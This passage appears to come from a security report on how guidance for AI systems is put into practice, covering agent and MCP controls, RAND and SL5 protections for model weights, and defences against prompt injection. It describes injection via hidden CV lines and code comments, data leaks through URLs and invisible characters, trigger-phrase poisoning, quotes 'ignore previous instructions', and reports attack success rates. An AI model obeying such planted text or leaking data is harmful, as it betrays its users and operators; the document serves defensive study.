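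The Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends giving agents a list of permitted tools, checking access on every tool call, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Its *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* explains that an attacker who alters an agent's memory can change what the agent does later. CIS therefore advises firms to restrict access to the memory, set rules for deleting from it, and check its contents before the agent uses them.

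After a firm approves a tool server, the server's owner may change what its tools do, which security specialists call a "rug pull". The fixed permissions of the expenses agent would not solve this problem. The Center for Internet Security's MCP guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, advises firms to record what each server offers when they approve it, look for later changes, and block new capabilities by default. An engineer can test the default block by adding a tool to a test server and checking that the agent cannot call it.

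CIS also wants the server or a gateway, never the model, to decide whether an action is allowed, as the email service does in the expenses example. Jonathan Sander of Astrix Security, a company that worked on the guides, adds that firms should control changes to a system's standing instructions as strictly as changes to any other configuration. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (2026), he advises firms to begin with an inventory of their models, agents, servers and credentials, because they cannot protect what they don't know about.

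### What the Coalition for Secure AI found missing

The Coalition for Secure AI's governing board approved the coalition's review of existing frameworks on 14 July 2025, before the Cisco catalogue and the CIS guides existed. Its members concluded that the largest problem was the gap between frameworks and implementation. They thought readers of NIST's risk frameworks would understand their risks but often struggle to reduce them, and that NIST had assumed traditional software releases, although many firms update models continuously. They found that an Amazon Web Services guide to dividing security responsibilities had too little practical detail. They also noted that CISA had left AI out of its model for "zero trust", an approach in which no user or device has automatic access.

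The coalition thinks ATLAS lacks the defensive playbooks that accompany MITRE's older work on conventional attacks. This criticism is a little harsh, since ATLAS does list mitigations, but it is partly fair because users still have to link those mitigations to controls, as Huang and colleagues did.

The coalition describes security teams caught between advice to "establish AI governance" and advice to "implement gradient masking", with nothing in between. Gradient masking hides information that attackers use to craft hostile inputs, but researchers from MIT and Berkeley showed in 2018 that attackers could usually get around it. The advice to use it is specific enough to implement, but a team that followed it could end up with a false sense of security.

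The coalition also identifies three features of AI that older frameworks handle badly. Some weaknesses appear only through interaction, so engineers cannot find them by inspecting the code. A model treats its input text as both data and instructions, so security engineers lose a separation they normally rely on. The same version of a model can also answer the same question differently, so testers learn less from a version number than they would with ordinary software.

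The coalition's advice is often no more specific than what it criticises. For example, it tells firms to create special privilege levels for agents but doesn't define any. Its advice on responding to incidents is better because it gives steps that a team can rehearse. If a model starts to leak data, the coalition recommends limiting access to the model, filtering its output for sensitive patterns, and keeping the prompts and answers as evidence.

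### Universities and government working groups

Universities write fewer control catalogues, but the catalogues depend on academic work. The CSA refers model providers to ATLAS and to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2. Alina Oprea, a professor at Northeastern University, wrote the taxonomy's first edition with a NIST researcher and two employees of a security company. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintains a repository of more than 1,000 AI risks, which the coalition finds useful for discovering risks but of little help in reducing them. The same is true of much academic work, although researchers would reply that finding the problems has to come first.

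Universities are also freer than companies to publish disappointing measurements. Huang and colleagues reported how often their own assessors disagreed and how little two common security tools helped. A company selling an assessment tool would have had little reason to publish either finding. Similarly, the 2018 paper on gradient masking reported breaking defences that other researchers had proposed.

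The third contribution is trained people. The coalition wants firms to have testers who understand both security and the internal workings of machine learning, and notes that knowing how a model learns helps in attacking it, but few security professionals have had that training. Governments have started to support research and training in this area. The UK launched its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with partners including the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's involvement gives academics a link to people who see real attacks.

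Firms and academics also help draft official guidance. NIST opened a Slack channel for its overlay project, where outsiders can discuss drafts with the staff who write them. In February 2024 it founded a consortium on AI safety with more than 200 members, including AI developers and universities. NIST staff still decide what goes into the text in both groups, whereas companies in the Coalition for Secure AI write the text themselves. The SL5 Task Force, another joint effort, works on the highest level of protection for model weights.

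### Do vendors write guidance that favours their products?

Two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence Security, helped to write the CIS guides, so the guides are a good test of whether firms recommend whatever they sell. According to the press release on Zawya, Astrix sells software that finds a company's AI agents and the credentials they use and corrects excessive privileges, while Cequence protects applications and the interfaces between them. Cequence's products include a gateway that sits between agents and a company's systems. Sander describes Astrix as the principal author of the guides on models and agents.

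The advice overlaps with the products. CIS tells firms to control agents' credentials, which is Astrix's business, and to have a server or gateway authorise each request, which is Cequence's. Cequence also uses the guides as advertising. Cequence Security's *Cequence AI Gateway* page lists co-authorship under "Industry Recognition". In *CIS MCP Security Guide*, Dasher (2026), Cequence's vice president of marketing, explains why the new guide matters. CIS then listed the article as a media mention on its own website (Center for Internet Security, *CIS MCP Security Guide*, 2026), although its author works for a company that co-wrote the guide.

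Overlap alone doesn't show that the advice is wrong, and organisations with nothing to sell agree with it on the main points. ETSI, NIST and the Five Eyes agencies all recommend least privilege for AI systems. The advice to start with an inventory suits Astrix, but CIS had put inventories first among its controls long before the partnership. A firm can also follow the authorisation rule without buying a gateway if its existing services can refuse requests.

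Bias is more likely to affect what vendors leave out. CIS's summaries of its guides recommend human approval for high-impact actions, but unlike the Five Eyes guidance, they don't recommend limiting agents to low-risk work. A company that sells security for agents loses business when customers decide not to use agents, so it has a financial reason to leave that advice out.

Self-interest is more obvious in other catalogues. Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with four alternatives on seven criteria. Cisco's gets a "Yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one. The criteria closely follow Cisco's own design principles, so the result isn't surprising. A criterion for linking attacks to remedies might have favoured ATLAS. The coalition asserts that companies "urgently need AI security products" in a paper by people who mostly work for technology and security companies,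 some of which sell such products.

The common view that only practitioners know what can be built is partly right. CIS warns firms not to treat an MCP session ID as proof of identity, and not to let a server pass on the access tokens it receives. People who have run these systems are the most likely to know about such mistakes. Those without that experience can easily make mistakes like the one the Five Eyes agencies made about mutual TLS.

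Practitioners at banks and hospitals that run AI systems also know what works, and they have less reason than vendors to exaggerate the need for products. The coalition's paper has a contributor from PayPal, for example. Independent review also helps, as when British officials reviewed Sotiropoulos's guide. The press release for the CIS guides describes the expertise that each vendor contributed, but not how CIS dealt with the vendors' commercial interests.

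### Who is missing

The coalition's paper lists 16 leads, contributors, editors and reviewers. Fifteen have addresses at companies such as Trend Micro, Cisco, Amazon and Dell, and the other uses a private address. None has a university address, and almost none works for a small firm. A start-up with five engineers can hardly spare one for a working group, but the absence of small firms affects the guidance. The chief technology officer of Cequence described the CIS guides as a record of what his company had learned at "the world's largest enterprises", and a questionnaire with 320 questions suits an organisation with a compliance department. CIS does sort its safeguards into groups, so a small firm can begin with the most basic ones.

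People who are affected by an AI system but do not build, buy or use it are also largely absent. Google divides responsibilities between the creators and consumers of models, and all five of the CSA's roles belong to organisations that build, host or use AI. A job applicant whose CV goes through a screening model has no role in either scheme. The coalition excludes fairness, bias and consumer privacy from its work.

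The CSA's control on incident response (SEF-03) requires a firm to plan how to notify its own departments, affected customers, and important business partners such as suppliers. If an attacker extracted applicants' details from the screening model, the applicants would be in none of these groups. A firm that followed only the control's wording could therefore leave them out of its plan, even though data protection law in Europe may require it to tell them.

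## How is the instruction to protect model weights carried out?

ETSI requires developers to protect confidential weights proportionately but doesn't specify what the protection should be proportionate to. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offers an answer with five security levels, ranked by the strength of the attacker each should stop. Picking a level gives a firm a rough threat model and a list of the measures RAND considers the minimum for that level.

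RAND focused on weights because a thief gains so much by stealing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Weights are also easier to protect than most secrets, because the files are very large and few uses of a model require anyone to read them in full. Still, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta and Mistral.

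### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from government national security bodies. From these interviews and published sources, it compiled 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password guessing to armed break-ins. It defined five classes of attacker and had the experts estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each class. Each class has a corresponding security level, and RAND placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Higher levels also include all the measures of the levels below them.

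| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and an access log for weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; encryption whenever they travel |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people |
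| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A network with no outside connection (from the SL5 Standard, described below) |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for an ordinary company, because at SL3 the company has to start defending against its own employees. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which includes no measures designed to stop them.

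The levels rest on expert judgement, which is weakest for the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about what less capable attackers could do but differed much more about states, especially about side-channel attacks (which read secrets from physical traces such as radio emissions) and stockpiles of unpublished software flaws. RAND also notes that most advanced state attacks never become public, so its estimates may be too low. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company. If an attack had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

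### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology that began in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a developer could build. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They thank senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, but caution that those they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. A web copy marked as updated on 4 June is still numbered 0.1 and contains the same 43 controls (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

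In their threat model, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The operation lasts years, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and uses infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The main user of the standard would be a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

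Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that NIST is also adapting for ordinary AI users. So far it includes only controls that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and hardware, and the team plans to add the rest later. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

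The design starts with an isolated network, one with no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and offices, as long as every machine on it is inside a "Red Zone", a room built to some of the rules US intelligence agencies use for secret material. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time, so nobody can follow a colleague in.

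Within this network, the machines that can read the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Shielded racks reduce these machines' radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The other systems, including those where AI agents run experiments, are outside the enclaves, so an agent can write and run untested code without giving that code direct access to the weights.

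Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding there. Researchers who study a model's internals often write a few lines of code, look at the result, and then decide what to try next. In an enclave, they would have to submit each piece of code for testing and signing before running it.

Links between buildings pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, a spy tapping the cable must still get past the other's encryption. Using two devices makes the link less reliable, since each should block traffic when it fails and a failure in either one cuts the link. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements as an open question.

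The staff rules have five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, but the company can check it only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. The top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and their references. Only people in the top tier can enter a Red Zone unescorted, two authorised people must always be present, and at least one top-tier employee must help approve any operation on the weights. A spy service that had bribed one custodian would still need to bribe or deceive another person.

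Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may not be enough against a nation-state, and that companies may need government help. Labour and privacy laws also limit what companies can do. The draft lists California and Illinois as places where monitoring employees may not be feasible, and it does not settle on a method for screening foreign staff.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

If these measures fail and an attacker takes control of a machine in the enclave, the last barrier is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time. RAND had already listed one at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues put theirs under SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which was hard to implement in NIST's sample overlay. They want hardware to enforce the cap so that an attacker can't lift it by taking over the software.

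The limiter doesn't have to recognise the weights. It counts bits, so an attacker gains nothing by encrypting the files or disguising them as ordinary text. The time needed to copy a model is

time = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, has 8 trillion bits. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap, so the rates in the table are illustrative. The last column shows how much English text the same connection could carry, at six bytes per word.

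| Cap | Time to copy the weights | Text at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 208 million words a second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.1 million words a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 21,000 words a second |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 2,100 words a second |

A cap of 1 Mbit/s, slow even for a home internet connection, could supply continuous text to 5,000 people reading 250 words a minute. Model weights are so much larger than text that a cap that barely affects a research team can delay a thief for months.

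Whether 93 days is long enough depends on what else the company does. An attacker could halve the time by first rounding the weights to half a byte each, which usually makes a model only slightly worse, and the assumed attacker is willing to spend years. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to work even if nobody notices the theft, but a 1 Mbit/s cap probably wouldn't do that against such an attacker. The company would have to set a lower cap or notice the transfer in time. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend monitoring, including for steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking traffic.

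The bandwidth cap works less well for a public service. One million people reading its output at once would need about 200 Mbit/s, and at that rate an attacker could extract the weights in 11 hours. RAND described online access for customers as a common use that makes isolation harder. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no public access to the SL5 network, so a company that wants to sell access to a model would have to protect it in some other way.

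Limiting bandwidth is also less effective for small models, since one with 10 billion parameters would take only 22 hours to copy out at 1 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that other controls are necessary when it isn't.

A company can work within a small cap on outgoing data by sending less out of the enclave. For example, it can delete the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave would carry it out.

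An egress limit does little to protect ideas. A 10,000-word description of a new training method is about 60,000 bytes and would cross a 1 Mbit/s connection in half a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 report, covers this kind of knowledge. It exists in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass it on in a short conversation. RAND lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes another set of five protection levels. Thiergart and colleagues count research methods among the assets to protect, but only the isolated network and the rules for staff and buildings do much to stop them leaking.

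### Why the limit gets in the way of training

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power. Microsoft, for example, connects distant sites with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in near real time, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication.

During training, the sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each group of machines has calculated from its share of the data. A full set of gradients has one number for every parameter, so at one byte per number it is as large as the weights. A single exchange at 1 Mbit/s would take 93 days. To exchange gradients just once a day, the sites would need about 93 Mbit/s, which is also fast enough for a thief to copy the weights in a day.

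Thiergart and colleagues therefore forbid direct network links between enclaves and require larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. As a speculative example, they mention reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry each site's gradients to the others once a day. Compression might also help, since a developer who could shrink the gradients a hundredfold could exchange them about once a day even at 1 Mbit/s. But they concede that their rule may make training across several sites infeasible, and they ask readers for better ideas.

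The disks are also an exception to the cap. A courier can carry out a one-terabyte disk in a minute, while sending the same data over the network would take 93 days. Protection then depends on the encryption keys and the two people who approved the transfer. Trying to send a large dummy file out of the enclave tests the cap but not this route. The catalogue requires exfiltration tests, but Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide how often to run them.

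They might relax the rule if someone showed that long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, but they are not sure that even several encryption devices in a row would be enough. Guo and Tomlinson warn more generally that attackers can intercept or alter traffic on the connections between sites.

### What developers say they have built

Developers publish far less about their own defences than the Task Force publishes about ideal ones. RAND regards some of this secrecy as legitimate, since a company can't responsibly disclose every detail of its security. Most of the public information comes from the companies themselves.

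Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in May 2025, when it activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights and a list of the programs allowed to run on staff devices. It also reported early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Unlike the cap in the SL5 Standard, these limits depended on noticing unusual traffic and then blocking it. Anthropic said it hoped eventually to make them so low that it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected. It aimed ASL-3 mainly at attackers less capable than states, so the measures should not be expected to meet SL5.

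The measures OpenAI described in 2024 included requiring more than one person to approve access to the storage for research weights and blocking outgoing network traffic to any address not on an approved list. Without a cap on volume, an attacker who controlled one approved address could still copy a model quickly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched thresholds of model capability to recommended security levels based on RAND's. These recommendations describe the protection the company thought future models would need, not what it had built.

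All of these descriptions are self-reported, and the companies may have changed their defences since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a less reassuring account, in which current best practice at leading AI organisations does not reach SL5 and, on the present path, probably will not before AI systems can automate AI research. The Task Force has an interest in saying so because its purpose is to close this gap, but it also works closely with the developers' security staff.

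The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, and expected the practice to decline. RAND's SL2 requires companies to store weights only on servers. If the speaker was right, some developers of very capable models had not fully adopted a basic measure against opportunistic criminals, even though discussion had already turned to defending against spies.

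### What developers cannot yet buy or build

Even a developer with unlimited money couldn't meet the SL5 Standard today. One obstacle is the accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An ordinary server, the host, controls each accelerator by loading its data and starting its programs. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory.

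Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this by processing data in a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. After the computation, it encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. The accelerator has to control all of this, because a compromised host could switch off any protection it manages. Traffic between accelerators also needs encryption, and the chips need to resist physical tampering, since the weights are unencrypted during computation.

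According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chips only partly protect model weights. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A company that rents Blackwell chips and turns on confidential computing could therefore be well protected against a dishonest administrator but not against a spy with access to the building and a laboratory.

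Guo and Tomlinson are more optimistic about confidential computing, which they describe as protecting data from data-centre operators, operating systems and hackers. This is a fair description of its purpose, but they don't discuss its dependence on the host. They do warn about other weaknesses of accelerators. If a chip doesn't clear its memory properly after a task, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Researchers have also badly damaged a model's accuracy by changing data in a graphics processor's memory. They used a method related to "Rowhammer", in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change.

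Signed code still leaves a gap, because an attacker might steal the weights by combining approved operations that couldn't do so alone. For example, one operation could move part of the weights into shared memory, and another could write the contents of that memory to a file. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the host's processor. Alternatively, a developer could merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing. This wouldn't need the chip makers' cooperation, but it would make the software more complicated, and nobody knows whether it would suit all the work done in an enclave.

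Manufacturers need years to design such features into a chip, so developers would have to ask for them long before they order. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of the chips when they arrive. The tester tries to read protected memory from the host, checks the cryptographic proof of the chip's identity, and tries to load unsigned firmware. Engineers can repeat this test, and it gives a clear result. It isn't yet known whether any chip that can pass will be available in time.

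Outside data is a harder problem because an isolated network still needs new training data, code and research papers. An attacker without access to the network can hide something harmful in any of these before the company brings them in. Poisoned training data might teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, and a piece of code might contain instructions meant for the AI system that reviews it.

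Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening. Data that the screening flags or can't classify goes into quarantine for human review, though companies with too much of it may review only a sample. This procedure would catch known attacks, but a clever attack that the software classifies as harmless gets through without human review. Their overview describes automatic detection followed by human review as the condition for release, but the control itself sends data to human review only if the screening flags it or can't classify it.

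They write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. They tell companies to fund research on detection in the meantime, and to record which version of the screening software checked each item so that they can check it again when better software exists. Such a record would help a company find a poisoned dataset later, but the company may already have trained a model on that data.

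Both obstacles are partly matters of research and industrial policy, which one company can't settle alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### What data-centre standards leave out

Most developers will not build to SL5 and will start from the standards that data centres already use. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares several of them with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train advanced models. The standards include SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and the CSA's control matrices. The foundation found that the most widely used standards weren't designed for such a data centre, although many of their controls remain essential.

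The foundation found that existing standards don't adequately cover the access to or integrity of checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. A developer who saves one every day for three months and deletes none has about 90 of them, and the last would be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. The foundation recommends treating the systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged, with strong access controls. The access policy in the first example of this report, which admitted two accounts to one storage location, would have to cover all of these copies.

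The standards also assume that a security team can inspect traffic at certain points. Conventional data centres concentrate on traffic entering and leaving, but in a training cluster by far the most data moves between accelerators inside the building. The foundation notes that these internal networks have no inspection points and that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at their speeds. This is a good argument for egress limits, which apply only at the boundary and don't require anyone to understand the traffic. But a limit would not help a company notice an intruder inside the cluster altering a training run.

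The small management processors in each server are another weak spot. Administrators use them to restart machines, change settings and install firmware remotely, even when the operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson explain that an attacker who controls one may be able to install malicious code that survives a full reinstall of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation advises companies to isolate the network connecting these processors and protect it as strictly as their most sensitive systems, because a break-in there could spread across the whole cluster.

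Writing for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson reach a similar conclusion, that AI data centres still lack established security standards and guidelines of their own. Their draft, SP 800-239, was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026 and is meant to help prepare such guidelines. They look for the ways AI data centres differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. For example, an AI data centre answers requests from many outside users, so the point where those requests enter needs much more protection.

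The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related NIST effort, although they briefly describe threats from suppliers and insiders. The draft therefore omits most of what the SL5 Standard requires of buildings and people. An engineer defending weights against a state would find measures for physical security and staff vetting in the Task Force's draft, and a broader account of computing threats in NIST's.

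The two drafts differ most in how much they require. Guo and Tomlinson mention in one sentence that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but they don't advise companies on when to do so or how low to set the limit. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit from anyone who claims to meet their standard, but they haven't decided how low it should be either.

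Neither draft helps much with the decision a company faces during an attack. If a monitoring system reports that an unknown program may be copying checkpoints from a cluster during a training run, the safest response is to disconnect the cluster. That would stop an expensive run, perhaps for a false alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions, and recommends that companies write specific response plans in advance for weight theft and for poisoned checkpoints.

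## How is the instruction to defend against prompt injection carried out?

ETSI's standard gives engineers even less guidance on prompt injection than on model weights, since none of its provisions names the attack. Engineers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, filter the models' input and output text, or design the surrounding system so that a model that follows an injected instruction can do little harm. The design approach gives the strongest protection, but agents built that way often finish far fewer of their tasks.

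### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Security engineers often take prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a surname, so a visitor who types SQL instead can add a command that the database will run.

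Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the blank as a value, so if an attacker types SQL there, the database only searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

A language model has no such blank, as David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can write "treat the following as data" above the email, but that warning is only more tokens, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead. In his example, a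 recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling it to approve him for interview.

He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The Five Eyes agencies had warned that agents could become a "confused deputy". He calls language models "inherently confusable" because programmers can't repair this weakness in them as they can in an ordinary confused deputy. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and says that a language model may not suit the job if an organisation can't tolerate that risk. His post is less formal than the centre's guidance, but its advice follows the structure of the ETSI specification, so it partly fills the gap in the standard.

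### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. The developer's standing instructions normally rank first, the user's requests second, and text that arrives through tools, such as emails and web pages, last. The model should treat text from tools as information only. The training examples include instructions of different ranks that conflict, and the training favours answers that obey the higher-ranked one.

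*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) includes a small test of this kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The test used the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, an ETH Zurich benchmark in which an agent does jobs such as paying a bill while reading data that contains an attack. The original model carried out the attacker's task in 4.24% of cases. Training on good examples cut this to 0.91%, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to zero. The model also completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack, 28% instead of 25%. However, few attacks had worked on the original model, perhaps because it was too weak to finish most tasks, including the attacker's.

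NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a much stronger model and got a less reassuring result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random selection of the benchmark's office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%.

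The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what an agent is doing. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the 81% figure is little guide to how its current models would do. The result still shows that a low score against known attacks doesn't predict how a model will do against new ones.

CAISI also tried five attacks with different goals, such as running a malicious program or sending out a login code. They succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average chance of at least one success rose to 80%. It would have been almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, so some attacks must have succeeded much less consistently than others. A firm therefore needs the rate for each kind of damage as well as the average. For example, CAISI found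 that stealing a large number of files succeeded less often than running a malicious program, but the theft could still do great harm.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. One success is easy to reach with so many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks got through. Still, an attacker who can email thousands of assistants at almost no cost needs only a low success rate. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

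Newer models resist the standard attacks better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDojo's standard attack on agents with no added defence. The attack succeeded in 59% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but in only 0.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Training probably explains much of the difference, and a firm can get this benefit just by choosing its model carefully.

### Filtering what goes in and out

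A filter checks what the agent is about to read or send. The crudest kind looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can keep rewording the same order. A more flexible filter uses a classifier, a small AI model that estimates whether a passage contains an attack.

Ma and colleagues show that a classifier can block too much or too little. One called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on all five models they tested. But with PIGuard in place, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash completed only 5% of its travel tasks, down from 80%, because such filters also remove harmless text that the agent needs. Meta's Prompt Guard did little harm to the agent's work but stopped few attacks, lowering the standard attack's success rate from 59% to 54% with GPT-4o-mini.

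Some developers leave outside text in place and mark it as data, for example with special characters. With this marking, the success rate of the standard attack fell from 59% to 52% on GPT-4o-mini but rose from 50% to 54% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to beat the defence in use, have defeated most of the published filters that researchers have tried them on.

Output filters face a similar problem, because an agent can leak data in forms that look harmless. It can put a password into a web address that somebody then opens, or encode a secret in an email in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) list both tricks in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and conclude that filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee to stop them all.

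### Six designs that limit a deceived model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at companies such as Google, IBM and Swisscom and at universities including ETH Zurich, doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They therefore ask which limited agents could still do useful work. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that move towards this goal.

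| Pattern | How it works | What hidden instructions can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if they are in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change what those actions contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document wrongly sorted |
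| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Falsify the results that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and has tool-less models read outside text | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database search, but not the answer |

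The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that collects invoices for an accounts department. A model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and ordinary software gathers the matches. A malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake one. Context minimisation guards against dishonest users. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the system turns the message into a search for current offers and deletes the original message before replying, so the demand has no effect on the wording of the reply.

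A fixed plan isn't always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that organises a user's files and may only search for and move them. A hidden instruction could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public drive. Both actions would be in the plan, but the attacker would have chosen which files to move and where. To prevent this, the system also has to check the data each action uses.

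### One malicious email in CaMeL

In 2025, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system that does both. It is an example of the code-then-execute pattern and builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress".

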